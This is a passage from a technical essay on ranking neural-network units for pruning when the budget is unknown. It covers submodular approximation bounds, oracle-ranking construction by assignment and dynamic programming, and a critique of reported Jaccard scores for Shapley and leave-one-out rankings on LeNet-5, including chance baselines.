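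Redundant units can belong to this class. Suppose four units form two groups, with strengths 5 and 4 in the first and 3 and 1 in the second, and only the strongest remaining unit in each group contributes. The full value is 8. Removing units in the order 1, 4, 3, 5 is optimal at every size, with losses of 0, 0, 3 and 8. Each unit here overlaps with only one other, whereas u in the earlier example overlapped with two units that didn't overlap with each other.

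Even when a perfect ranking exists, a given score may not produce it. The leave-one-out scores of the units with strengths 5, 4, 3 and 1 are 1, 0, 2 and 0. The unit with strength 5 gets a low score because the unit with strength 4 can replace it, so the leave-one-out ranking removes both before the unit with strength 3. At a budget of three removals, this ranking gives a loss of 5, while the best possible loss is 3. The Shapley values are 3, 2, 2.5 and 0.5, which give the perfect order.

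Leave-one-out does better in one of Peña and Nilsson's results. They show that the smallest set of features that keeps the full accuracy consists of exactly those whose individual removal lowers it. The result assumes that the classifier is the best possible one for whichever features remain, that no classes ever tie, and that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. The last assumption rules out exact copies, because removing either copy alone would not lower accuracy, but removing both might lower it a lot.

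### How much one order must lose

Submodularity can't ensure that the best subsets nest, but it limits how much value must be lost by using a single ranking. The standard results concern the units to keep. $\mathrm{OPT}(k)$ is the highest value that any $k$ units can achieve, and $S_k$ is the set of the first $k$ units added when following a ranking. The ranking's *competitive ratio* is the largest value of $\mathrm{OPT}(k)/v(S_k)$ over all sizes. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is optimal at every size, and a ratio of 2 means $S_k$ always has at least half of the best possible value.

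If the value is monotone, submodular and never negative, greedy selection has a ratio of at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.582$. Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, set out the classical argument, which is due to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. Fix a size $k$ and suppose that greedy selection has reached a set $S$. Adding all $k$ units of the best set would close the gap to $\mathrm{OPT}(k)$. By submodularity, their separate contributions to $S$ add up to at least that gap, so one of them must close at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy selection picks a unit that is at least as good. After $k$ steps the remaining gap is at most

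$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^k \mathrm{OPT}(k) \;\le\; \frac1e\,\mathrm{OPT}(k),$$

so the order keeps at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best value. For two units the bound is 75%, and for three it is 70%. Greedy selection never uses $k$ when it chooses a unit, so a single order satisfies the bound at every size.

Better orders exist, and Bienkowski and colleagues prove that every such function has one with a ratio of at most 1.373, which keeps at least 72.8% of the best value at every size. Their method starts from the best subset of each size, so it is impractical for large problems but practical for a layer that researchers have already searched exhaustively.

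They also show that no general guarantee can be better than 1.25. Their example is a 20-cell grid with five rows and four columns. The available units are the five rows and two of the columns, and the value is the number of cells covered. The best two units are the two columns, which cover 10 cells, while any other pair covers at most 8. The best five are the five rows, which cover all 20. An order that starts with both columns covers only 16 cells with its first five units. Every order therefore reaches at most 80% of the best value at either size two or size five. The best guarantee for this class lies between 1.25 and 1.373.

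Many problems aren't submodular. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) replaces submodularity with two weaker conditions. First, the value of two sets combined can't exceed the sum of their separate values. Second, every set $S$ must contain a unit whose removal lowers the set's value by at most the average per unit, $v(S)/|S|$, a condition the paper calls accountability. For monotone functions that meet both conditions, the paper constructs an order with a ratio of at most 2.618 (one plus the golden ratio), while greedy selection can be arbitrarily bad.

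*Incremental Maximization via Continuization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2023) shows that no deterministic method can guarantee a ratio below 2.246 between the best value and the order's value for all monotone, accountable functions. The paper's randomised method achieves a ratio of 1.772 between the best value and the order's expected value, and no randomised method can guarantee a ratio below 1.447.

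They also explain why some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose there are three units, a, b and c. If b and c are both present, the value is $M$, where $M$ is a large number. Otherwise, the value is 1 if a is present and 0 if it is not. An order must start with a to have any value at size one, but then its value at size two is only 1, while the best pair is worth $M$. Since $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed approximation factor can be guaranteed at every size.

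| Assumption about the value | Greedy order keeps at least | Some order always keeps at least | No general guarantee can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Monotone and submodular | 63% | 73% | 80% |
| Monotone and accountable | no guarantee | 38% | 45% |
| Monotone only | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The constants change when some units can't be combined. Hassin and Rubinstein studied matchings, which are sets of connections in a network where no two share an endpoint. According to Bernstein and colleagues, Hassin and Rubinstein showed that there is always one matching that meets the following guarantee for every $k$: its $k$ heaviest connections weigh at least $1/\sqrt2$, or about 71%, as much as the best matching of $k$ connections. A chain of three connections with weights 1, $\sqrt2$ and 1 shows that no better guarantee is possible. The middle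 connection is the best single choice and the two outer ones are the best pair, but the middle one can't be combined with either of them.

Units can also differ in size, as channels from different layers do, and the unknown budget may then be an amount of memory. *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity* (2013) studies how to order items for packing into a container of unknown capacity. Even if each item's value equals its size, no packing policy can guarantee a ratio of best possible value to packed value below the golden ratio, about 1.618. The items' values add up, so differences in size alone are enough to cause a conflict here.

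### Why these guarantees say little about removal loss

A guarantee that an order keeps 63% of the best value is weak when the aim is to remove a few units without noticeable damage. Suppose a network is 90% accurate and the best subset at some budget keeps 89%. An order that satisfies the guarantee could fall to 56%. Its removal loss would be 34 points, against 1 point for the oracle subset. In general, a competitive ratio of $\rho$ limits the regret only to

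$$D(P_K) - D(O_K) \;\le\; \left(1 - \frac1\rho\right)\mathrm{OPT}(n-K),$$

where $P_K$ is the ranking's prefix. This limit is largest at small budgets, where the best subset still keeps nearly all of the value and users would expect the least damage.

No similar guarantee is possible for the ratio between removal losses, even when the value is monotone and submodular. A larger version of the example with u, v and w shows why. Unit u covers 198 items. Units v and w each cover a different 99 of those items, plus one item that no other unit covers, so the three units together cover 200. Removing u alone loses nothing. If a ranking removes u first, its loss at a budget of two is 100, against 2 for the best pair, and this ratio grows without limit as we add shared items. If it removes v or w first, its loss at a budget of one is 1, against 0, so the ratio is infinite. But a ranking that removes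 v, then w, then u keeps at least 99.5% of the best value at every size. Its regret is one item at a budget of one and zero at a budget of two, so regret describes this ranking more sensibly than the ratio of losses does.

A more basic reason for caution is that keeping more units can make a network less accurate. In Cover's setting, the classifier is the best possible one for each set of measurements, so it can ignore a measurement that doesn't help. Without retraining, a pruned network's later layers still apply the weights they learned when every unit was present. A unit that adds a misleading signal can therefore still reduce accuracy, and removing a unit that corrected another's error leaves that error uncorrected. Retraining weakens this objection because a larger network can reproduce a smaller one by setting the extra units' outgoing weights to zero, so its lowest achievable training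 loss is never higher. But training may not find that solution, and accuracy on new data may still be worse.

Submodularity can fail as well. Accuracy counts an answer as right only if it scores higher than all the alternatives. If two units each supply half the evidence needed to overtake a wrong answer, adding the first leaves the answer wrong and adding the second corrects it. Units b and c in Disser and colleagues' example are such a pair.

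The same interactions occur between parts of an input. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) rank the regions of an image by their effect on a model's prediction, so that the top-ranked regions form an explanation of any chosen length. They use greedy selection from submodular optimisation but don't assume that the model's response is monotone or submodular, because regions can duplicate one another, work only in combination or interfere with its prediction. They found that interactions between regions were more complex in larger models and when a model's prediction was wrong.

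### Choosing a ranking by axioms

Another approach is to list properties that any reasonable ranking should have and see which method satisfies them. *Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) does this for rankings of features based on the performance of every subset, and proposes four requirements.

- Features that are interchangeable in every subset should tie.
- A feature that is never worse than another, and sometimes better, should rank higher.
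- A comparison between two features should depend only on how the subsets containing exactly one of them rank, regardless of the subsets' sizes.
- Drawing finer distinctions among the worst subsets shouldn't reverse a strict preference between two features.

They justify ignoring the sizes by pointing out that the number of features to select isn't fixed in advance, which is the problem of an unknown budget.

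Only one method, lexicographic excellence (lex-cel), meets all four requirements. It sorts the subsets by performance and ranks features higher the more often they appear in the best-performing group. If two features tie, it compares their counts in the next group, and so on.

Gourvès and colleagues compare lex-cel with the Shapley value in an example with three features. Features 2 and 3 are close substitutes, and using either or both gives a performance of 7. Adding feature 1 to either raises this to 10, but feature 1 alone gives 0. Lex-cel ranks feature 1 first because it appears in every subset that reaches 10. Its Shapley value is only 2, compared with 4 for each of the others, so the Shapley ranking puts it last.

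Neither ranking is optimal at every size. The feature that lex-cel ranks first gives a performance of 0, while the best single feature gives 7. The two features that the Shapley value ranks highest give 7, while the best pair gives 10. The order 2, 1, 3 achieves the best performance at every size, but it places feature 1 between two interchangeable features, which the first requirement forbids. Both methods satisfy that requirement, so neither can produce this order, however we break the tie between features 2 and 3. A fair measure of each feature's importance may therefore not give a good order for selecting features, even when the oracle subsets nest.

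Lex-cel gives the same ranking as leave-one-out if adding features never lowers performance and no two of the subsets with one feature missing perform equally well. Gourvès and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, lex-cel exactly matches a version that takes less computation because it evaluates only those subsets. This version gives each feature its leave-one-out score plus a constant that is the same for all features, so it produces the leave-one-out ranking. In the example with u, v and w, two of those subsets tie, but lex-cel still removes u first, as leave-one-out does, and has a loss of 4 at a budget of two.

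They also tested lex-cel against SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, by holding the $k$ highest-ranked features fixed and randomly changing the rest. Lex-cel was at least as good as SHAP for small $k$ and consistently better for larger $k$. Its link with leave-one-out would suggest this pattern, since a large $k$ leaves few features to change.

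## Building the oracle ranking

When the oracle subsets aren't nested, every ranking misses at least one of them. The best single ranking is then defined only once researchers choose how to measure the quality of each prefix and how much weight to give each budget. After that, a short calculation finds the best ranking exactly for any layer small enough to search exhaustively.

### Four measures of success

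Let $P_K$ be the first $K$ units of a ranking, and let the budgets run from 1 to $M$. Researchers could count the units that $P_K$ shares with the oracle subset $O_K$, compute the Jaccard index of the two sets, or use the removal loss $D(P_K)$. Each of these gives a number $g(P_K)$ for every budget, which they can add up using a weight $w_K$ for each budget:

$$\sum_{K=1}^{M} w_K\, g(P_K).$$

The best ranking would have the largest total across budgets for shared units or the Jaccard index, or the smallest total for removal loss. Minimising total removal loss also minimises total regret, because the losses of the oracle subsets are the same for every ranking. The fourth measure, worst regret, is the largest value of $D(P_K) - D(O_K)$ across all budgets.

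In the four-unit example, the oracle subsets for budgets one to three are {a}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. The order a, b, c, d matches the first and third subsets, with removal losses of 2, 7 and 3 points at budgets one, two and three. The order b, c, a, d matches the second and third, with losses of 5, 1 and 3 points.

| Measure over budgets 1 to 3 | a, b, c, d | b, c, a, d | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
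| Total shared units | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.778 | 0.667 | a, b, c, d |
| Jaccard index weighted by size | 0.778 | 0.833 | b, c, a, d |
| Total removal loss | 12 | 9 | b, c, a, d |
| Worst regret | 6 | 3 | b, c, a, d |

Shared units and the Jaccard index can disagree because the index doesn't rise in equal steps. If two sets of size $K$ share $s$ units, their index is

$$J = \frac{s}{2K-s}.$$

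At size five, the index is 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1 for zero to five shared units, so the fifth shared unit adds three times as much as the first. At any single budget, both measures rank the possible prefixes in the same order. They differ only in how much overlap is worth giving up at one budget to gain some at another.

Neither accounts for the amount of damage. At a budget of two, {a, b} and {b, d} each share one unit with the oracle subset {b, c}, but removing {a, b} lowers accuracy by 7 points and removing {b, d} lowers it by 25.

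The same issue arises in databases with uncertain entries, where different possible versions of the data give different rankings and a user wants one ranking close to all of them. *A Unified Approach to Ranking in Probabilistic Databases* (2009) shows that every ranking rule in a broad family gives the best consensus under some definition of distance. Calling a ranking the best is therefore not very informative without specifying the distance.

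### What the weights mean

The weights represent how likely each budget is. If they add up to 1, the weighted total is the average result over budgets drawn with those probabilities. A developer who plans to release two smaller versions of a network would put all the weight on those two budgets, and the ranking's other prefixes wouldn't affect the total.

Weighting budgets by size also treats larger budgets as more likely or more important. Over budgets one to five, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a budget of five counts five times as much as a budget of one. Even with equal weights, counting shared units also favours large budgets, because a prefix of five can share up to five units and a prefix of one can share only one. Dividing the count by $K$ removes this effect.

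In the four-unit example, the two orders have the same prefix at a budget of three, so the choice depends only on the ratio $w_1/w_2$. The order a, b, c, d is better on shared units if the ratio is above 1, on the Jaccard index if it is above 2/3, and on removal loss if it is above 2. If a developer thinks a budget of one is 1.5 times as likely as a budget of two, a ranks first under both overlap measures, but b or c ranks first under removal loss.

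Worst regret doesn't require probabilities, so it is useful when a developer has no basis for estimating them. However, it depends only on the budget where a ranking has the most regret, so a ranking with slightly higher worst regret loses even if it is much better at every other budget.

### Maximising shared units

When the measure is the number of shared units, finding the best ranking is an *assignment problem*, like matching workers to jobs when each pairing has a known value. Here the units are the workers and the positions in the ranking are the jobs. A unit in position $p$ belongs to every prefix of length $p$ or more, so it earns the total weight of all those budgets whose oracle subset contains it:

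$$e_{ip} = \sum_{K=p}^{M} w_K\,[\,i \in O_K\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if unit $i$ is in $O_K$ and 0 if it isn't. The value of a ranking is the sum of what its units earn in their positions. In the four-unit example, with equal weights of 1, the values are as follows.

| Unit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
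| c | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit a is in the oracle subsets for budgets one and three. If it is ranked first, it adds both weights to the score. If it is ranked second, it adds only the weight of budget three, because budget one includes only the first unit. The order a, b, c, d scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and so does b, c, a, d, while b, a, c, d scores 4. No order scores more than 5, but a ranking that matched every oracle subset would score 6. Standard algorithms solve assignment problems with hundreds of units in well under a second.

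Li and Deshpande (2008), in *Consensus Answers for Queries over Probabilistic Databases*, derive the same assignment problem. They look for the list of $k$ items that agrees best, on average, with the possible top-$k$ lists of an uncertain database. Their measure compares the first $i$ items for every $i$ up to $k$ and divides each overlap by $i$, so an item in position $j$ earns

$$\sum_{i=j}^{k} \frac1i \Pr(\text{the item is among the true top } i).$$

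In pruning, the oracle subsets are known, so each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.

They also analyse a shortcut that ignores positions and sorts items by their total weighted appearances across all sizes. With their weights, the list achieves at least $1/H_k$ of the best possible overlap, where $H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$. For $k = 5$, this guarantees only 44%. With equal weights in the four-unit example, a, b and c each appear in two oracle subsets, so the shortcut gives them equal totals and might return b, a, c, d. Solving the assignment problem avoids this and takes little extra computation.

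The choice of measure also affects how hard it is to find the best consensus. Li and Deshpande point out that the problem is NP-hard, even with only four rankings, if the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders.

### Dynamic programming for the other measures

The assignment method fails for the Jaccard index because the value of one more shared unit depends on how many the prefix already shares. It fails for removal loss because the units interact. But in both cases, a prefix's score depends only on which units it contains, not their order, so researchers can find the best ranking by *dynamic programming*, which solves small cases first and uses them to solve larger ones.

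Let $F(S)$ be the best total score of any ranking that removes the units in $S$ first, counting only the budgets up to the size of $S$. The last unit removed from $S$ must be one of its members. Taking that unit out leaves a smaller set whose best total is already known. So $F(\varnothing) = 0$, and

$$F(S) = w_{|S|}\,g(S) + \max_{i \in S} F(S \setminus \{i\}).$$

For removal loss, we take the minimum instead of the maximum. After computing the values for sets up to size $M$, we pick the best set of that size and work backwards, at each step removing the unit that gave the best total. The remaining units can follow in any order.

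*Scheduling partially ordered jobs faster than 2^n* (2011) explains why this works for a similar problem, ordering jobs to minimize their total completion time. Once we know which jobs come first, their order doesn't affect the best way to arrange the rest, so we only need to keep the best order for each set of jobs.

The table shows the calculation for total removal loss in the four-unit example, with equal weights. It leaves out the sets that contain d because each has a loss of at least 20 at these budgets, and we already know an order with a total loss of 12.

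| Set removed | Its own loss | Best set one unit smaller | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | empty | 2 |
| {b} | 5 | empty | 5 |
| {c} | 5 | empty | 5 |
| {a, b} | 7 | {a} | 9 |
| {a, c} | 7 | {a} | 9 |
| {b, c} | 1 | {b} or {c} | 6 |
| {a, b, c} | 3 | {b, c} | 9 |

Tracing back from {a, b, c} shows that a is removed last of the three, after b and c in either order, so the full order is b, c, a, d or c, b, a, d. A greedy method that always removed the least damaging unit would start with a and finish with a total of 12. Dynamic programming keeps the path through {b}, despite its worse first step, because it compares whole paths before choosing.

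For worst regret, let $r(S) = D(S) - D(O_{|S|})$ be the regret of removing $S$. The sum in the recurrence becomes a maximum:

$$W(S) = \max\Bigl\{ r(S),\; \min_{i \in S} W(S \setminus \{i\}) \Bigr\}.$$

In the example, $W(\{b,c\}) = 3$, from the regret of starting with b or c, while $W(\{a,b\}) = W(\{a,c\}) = 6$. The lowest possible worst regret at {a, b, c} is therefore 3. When several rankings tie for the lowest worst regret, we can discard every set with a higher regret and rerun the calculation to minimise total loss among the rest. *Quantum Speedups for Exponential-Time Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Ambainis, Balodis and colleagues, 2018) gives general versions of both recurrences, which cover many problems of ordering the points of a network.

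### What the calculation costs

*Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (Dallant and Kozma, 2026) describes how each ordering corresponds to exactly one chain of nested sets that grows by one unit at a time. Dynamic programming finds the best chain without listing every chain, using at most $n$ comparisons for each of the $2^n$ subsets.

| Units | Orderings | Sets |
|---|---|---|
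| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 4,096 |
| 20 | about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 1,048,576 |
| 25 | about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 33,554,432 |

The method dates from 1962, when Bellman, and separately Held and Karp, used it for the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Pruning needs only one entry per set, whereas the travelling salesman problem needs a separate entry for each city where a partial tour could end, because the length of the next leg depends on that city.

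Memory can run out before time does. With eight bytes per entry, 20 units need about 8 megabytes and 30 units need about 8.6 gigabytes. Dallant and Kozma show how to use less memory by taking more time. In one of their trade-offs, memory grows as $1.41^n$ and time as about $2.53^n$. Ignoring smaller factors, for 30 units this cuts the entries from about a billion to about 33,000 but raises the number of steps from a billion to about a trillion. *Ordering with precedence constraints and budget minimization* (2015) studies how to keep the highest point of a running total as low as possible, a problem similar to minimizing worst regret. It notes that such problems can also be solved in about $4^n$ steps with very little memory.

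These savings are of limited use for removal loss. A method that doesn't store the losses has to run the network again whenever it needs one, and this takes by far the most compute of any step in the procedure. The exhaustive search should therefore save the loss of every subset, not only the best ones.

The Jaccard index requires much less computation, because it depends only on the oracle subsets. For budgets one to five, those subsets contain at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 different units. Other units never increase the overlap, so we can leave them out of the first five positions. That leaves at most 4,943 non-empty sets of up to five units to consider, however wide the layer is. Finding the oracle subsets is still the hardest step.

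When oracle subsets tie in the dynamic programme, we only have to compare each prefix with every tied winner of its size and keep the highest score. The assignment method needs a separate run for each combination of winners, so three winners at each of five budgets would take $3^5 = 243$ runs.

### When the oracle ranking is an upper bound

The score of a ranking that maximises a measure is an upper bound on every other ranking's score. This holds only if researchers use the same weights, budgets and oracle subsets to build the ranking and to score its competitors. For removal loss, they must also use the same data, because a different ranking may do better on fresh examples.

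A ranking that maximises shared units may not give an upper bound on the weighted Jaccard index. In the four-unit example, the orders a, b, c, d and b, c, a, d both share five units with the oracle subsets, so the assignment method could return either. If it returned the first, the supposed upper bound on the size-weighted index would be 0.778, and an attribution method that produced the second would score higher, at 0.833.

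Breaking ties by the Jaccard index would solve the problem here, but not in general. Suppose a layer has 14 units and the only budgets are 2, 3 and 10. The oracle subsets are {u, x}, {u, y, z} and the other ten units.

- Removing the ten other units first shares 0, 0 and 10 units with the oracle subsets. The total is 10, and the size-weighted Jaccard index is 0.667.
- Removing u and nine of the ten first shares 1, 1 and 9. The total rises to 11, the maximum, but the index falls to 0.630.

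No ranking that shares 11 units has a size-weighted index above 0.630, so no ranking that maximises shared units reaches the best Jaccard score.

The maximum number of shared units does provide a valid ceiling if we use it differently. Since $2K - s$ is at least $K$,

$$K \cdot J = \frac{K s}{2K - s} \le s.$$

A ranking's size-weighted Jaccard total cannot exceed the number of units it shares, so its size-weighted average cannot exceed $T / \sum K$, where $T$ is the largest number of units any ranking can share. In the four-unit example, this ceiling is 5/6 (0.833), and one order reaches it. In the 14-unit example, it is 11/15 (0.733), which is above the true maximum of 0.667.

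### The missing construction

Adamczewski and colleagues write that their oracle ranking maximises the number of units it shares with the oracle subsets, and that it should limit the performance of every other ranking. But the scores they report use a different measure, the Jaccard index weighted by size, for budgets one to five. The two measures give different results in their own example, where the oracle subsets are {5} and {2, 7}. Starting with 5 and then 2 shares as many units with these subsets as starting with 2 and then 7, but gives a lower size-weighted index.

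They may have maximised the weighted index, in which case their bound is exact. They refer readers to an appendix for the details, but neither the PDF nor the web version of the preprint includes one. They also mention a codebase that holds their pruned networks but give no address, and searches turn up no public copy.

Adamczewski's doctoral thesis (2023), which ETH Zurich lists as open access, might contain the construction. Neither that listing nor a second catalogue record is detailed enough to tell.

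The earlier paper *Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) tested a network whose first two layers also had 10 and 20 units, and measured the accuracy of every subset of units in layers of up to 25. Those measurements would be enough to build an oracle ranking on any of the four measures, but the paper doesn't include them. Its appendix contains only charts of each unit's importance under two attribution methods, one of them the Shapley value.

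It is also unclear whether Adamczewski and colleagues built one oracle ranking for both tests, or one for choosing units to keep and another for choosing units to remove. Separate rankings would give a valid bound for each test, but a single ranking might not reach both bounds.

If their ranking does maximise shared units, with every budget counting equally, its score still limits how far the true ceiling can be above it. Rearranging the formula for the Jaccard index gives the fraction of units shared at each budget:

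$$\frac{s}{K} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

This curve flattens as $J$ rises, so the ranking, with a size-weighted average of $\bar J$, shares at most a fraction $2\bar J/(1+\bar J)$ of the units overall. No other ranking shares more, and a ranking's size-weighted index is at most the fraction it shares. The true ceiling therefore lies between $\bar J$ and $2\bar J/(1+\bar J)$. For the lowest reported ceiling, 0.6, the true value could be as high as 0.75.

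## Scoring importance methods against the oracle ranking

Adamczewski and colleagues used their oracle ranking to compare five ways of scoring the units of a small image classifier, and concluded that the Shapley value gives the best ranking. They computed exact Shapley values in two of their four tests, and the Shapley ranking came first in one and leave-one-out in the other. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score and how much accuracy each ranking loses.

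### The LeNet-5 experiment

The classifier, a reduced version of the early convolutional network LeNet-5, reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Adamczewski and colleagues ran their keep and remove tests on its first two layers, which have 10 and 20 units. For each ranking, they selected the $K$ highest-ranked units in the keep test and the $K$ lowest-ranked units in the remove test.

They describe the score as a sum of Jaccard indices weighted by subset size. For a perfect ranking to score 1, the weights must add up to 1, which gives

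$$\bar J = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{K=1}^{5} K\, J(P_K, O_K),$$

where $P_K$ is the set that the ranking selects and $O_K$ is the oracle subset.

Two of the five methods are leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value. The other three approximate the Shapley value. Partial-3 extends leave-one-out by also measuring the loss from removing pairs and triples of units. Permutation sampling averages each unit's contribution over a few random orders of adding the units. Regression measures the accuracy of a sample of subsets and looks for one number per unit, such that the numbers of the units in each subset add up to roughly its accuracy. Some subsets count more than others in this fit. A subset of $s$ units out of $n$ has the weight

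$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

so in a 10-unit layer a single unit counts 70 times as much as a set of five. If the sample included every subset, the fit would return the exact Shapley values.

| Test | Leave-one-out | Partial-3 | Regression | Permutations | Exact Shapley | Oracle ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, 10 units | 0.702 | 0.584 | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.874 |
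| Keep, 20 units | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.398 | 0.452 | not computed | 0.600 |
| Remove, 10 units | 0.916 | 0.878 | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Remove, 20 units | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.330 | 0.372 | not computed | 0.740 |

### What the scores support

The exact Shapley value scored highest at choosing units to remove from the 10-unit layer, with 0.944 compared to the oracle's 1. At choosing units to keep in the same layer, leave-one-out scored higher than the Shapley value, 0.702 to 0.688. Adamczewski and colleagues write that the exact Shapley ranking resembles the oracle ranking most, but they don't mention this exception.

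They say they had to use approximate Shapley scores for the 20-unit layer, although Adamczewski and Park had already measured every subset of a layer that size in 2019. Without the exact scores, it is unclear whether the approximations did poorly on this layer because they were inaccurate or because the Shapley value itself ranks the layer's units poorly.

Adamczewski and colleagues also write that leave-one-out deteriorates drastically in the larger layer, and suggest that the units there interact more. In the removal test, however, every method deteriorated. Leave-one-out fell from 0.916 to 0.330 and permutation sampling from 0.918 to 0.372, while regression had the same scores as leave-one-out in both layers. The keep test supports their claim better, because leave-one-out scored 0.332 in the larger layer and permutation sampling scored 0.452. Even there, width may not be the cause, because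 the 20-unit layer receives the first layer's output and so does a different job.

Partial-3 is the most puzzling of the five methods because it uses more information than leave-one-out but scored lower on both tests of the 10-unit layer. In the 20-unit layer, measuring every unit, pair and triple takes 1,350 evaluations, compared with 20 for leave-one-out. The extra evaluations raised the removal score by 0.034 and left the keep score unchanged.

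Leave-one-out has an advantage in the removal test if its scores and the oracle subsets come from the same data, because the unit with the lowest leave-one-out score is then, by definition, the best single unit to remove. Ties aside, leave-one-out therefore gets full marks at a budget of one, which adds 0.067 to its test score. Any method that shares its data with the oracle subsets also shares their chance errors, which can increase the overlap. Adamczewski and colleagues don't say whether they used separate data for the scores and the subsets.

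### One network or several?

Under the stated scoring rule, some of these scores could not have come from a single network. Suppose a ranking misses $m$ of the $K$ units in an oracle subset. Out of a total weight of 15, it loses

$$K(1-J) = \frac{2Km}{K+m}.$$

Missing one unit gives a loss of 1 at a budget of one, 1.333 at two, 1.5 at three, 1.6 at four and 1.667 at five. The next possible loss is 2, from missing both units at a budget of two. Errors at two different budgets give a total loss of at least 2.333.

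The oracle ranking's score of 0.874 implies a loss of 15 × (1 − 0.874) = 1.89, which falls between 1.667 and 2. No ranking of one layer can have that loss. The exact Shapley score of 0.944 implies a loss of 0.84, which is less than the loss from the smallest possible mistake. Neither score would be attainable with equal weights either, because the closest attainable scores to 0.874 would be 0.867 and 0.886, and the highest score below 1 would still be 0.933.

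The most likely explanation is that Adamczewski and colleagues averaged five runs. All 22 scores are multiples of 0.002, and the average of five numbers with two decimal places is always a multiple of 0.002. For example, four runs at 0.93 and one at 1 average exactly 0.944. If the third decimals were random, the chance that all 22 would be even is about one in four million. The runs must have used different networks or different validation data, because leave-one-out, the exact Shapley value and the oracle subsets involve no random sampling. But Adamczewski and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so they may instead have used a scoring rule that differs from their description.

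If there were five runs, the oracle ranking's removal score of 1 means that the best sets to remove from the 10-unit layer were nested in every run. Leave-one-out's lead of 0.014 over the Shapley value in the keep test would total 0.07 over the five runs, about the score lost by putting the wrong unit first in one of them. The Shapley value's lead of 0.028 in the removal test would equal two such mistakes. Neither lead is strong evidence that one method is better than the other. The largest difference between leave-one-out and permutation sampling is 0.120, in the keep test on the 20-unit layer, which is more than the score lost by putting the wrong unit first in all five runs.

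These differences were reported without error bars, so it is unclear how far to trust them. Molchanov and colleagues did report the spread of their results in their 2019 paper. When they pruned a small image classifier to about 35% of its neurons, their oracle gave an accuracy of 89.72% ± 0.10 and their Taylor score gave 89.78% ± 0.18, which makes the two indistinguishable. They also recomputed their oracle on test data instead of training data. The two versions had a correlation of 95.67%. Switching between them changed the oracle's correlations with the scores that take less compute by 0.04 on average and left the order of the methods the same.

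Adamczewski and colleagues also don't report how many samples they used for the oracle comparison. In their later compression experiments, they used 1,000 to 5,000 samples for regression and 5 to 10 random orders for permutation sampling. The number matters because 1,000 samples would be almost as many as the 1,024 subsets of the 10-unit layer, which are enough to compute exact values. A public code repository from Adamczewski's related work, *dirichlet pruning*, uses three Shapley samples by default and 30 in one example. Its instructions include Shapley pruning for LeNet but no command for building an oracle ranking.

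### What a random ranking would score

A random ranking also shares some units with the oracle subsets, especially in a narrow layer. Ancona and colleagues show how much a random baseline can change how we read a result. They removed units from an image classifier one at a time and measured the average rise in its loss, so lower values are better. Magnitude and the Taylor score both got 0.47, about the same as random removal at 0.48 ± 0.01, while Shapley values got 0.31 ± 0.01.

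For the Jaccard index, we can calculate the baseline exactly. The first $K$ units of a random ranking are equally likely to be any of the $\binom{n}{K}$ sets of that size. To share exactly $s$ units with the oracle subset, a set must contain $s$ of its $K$ units and $K-s$ of the $n-K$ others. The number of shared units therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(s) = \frac{\binom{K}{s}\binom{n-K}{K-s}}{\binom{n}{K}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[J_K] = \sum_{s=0}^{K} \Pr(s)\,\frac{s}{2K-s}.$$

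A paper on brain connectivity, *Structure-informed functional connectivity driven by identifiable and state-specific control regions*, uses the same derivation to find the expected overlap between two random sets of brain regions.

With a budget of two in a 10-unit layer, there are 45 possible pairs. One matches the oracle subset and has a Jaccard index of 1, 16 share one unit with it and have an index of 1/3, and 28 share no units and have an index of 0. The expected index of a pair chosen uniformly at random is therefore (1 + 16/3)/45 = 0.141.

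| Budget | Expected index, 10 units | Expected index, 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.141 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.271 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.350 | 0.155 |
| Weighted by size | 0.255 | 0.116 |

The baseline can be much higher for larger sets. In an example from *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, two random sets of 67 and 65 items drawn from the same 100 typically have a Jaccard index of about 0.5.

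Weak agreement between two rankings can look strong if chance is ignored. Adamczewski and Park compared the Shapley value with "importance switches", scores learned by training an adjustable weight on each unit. In a 10-unit layer trained on MNIST, the two methods shared three of their top five units. Adamczewski and Park describe agreement on more than half of the top units as evidence that some units are inherently more important. But two random sets of five from 10 units share at least three exactly half the time. In the 20-unit layer, the methods shared four of their top five, which is much stronger evidence because random sets share at least four only about once in 200 times.

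To correct a score for chance, we divide its lead over the random baseline by the oracle ranking's lead:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\bar J_{\text{method}} - \bar J_{\text{chance}}}{\bar J_{\text{oracle}} - \bar J_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A random ranking gets 0% on average and the oracle ranking gets 100%. For permutation sampling in the removal test on the 20-unit layer, the calculation is

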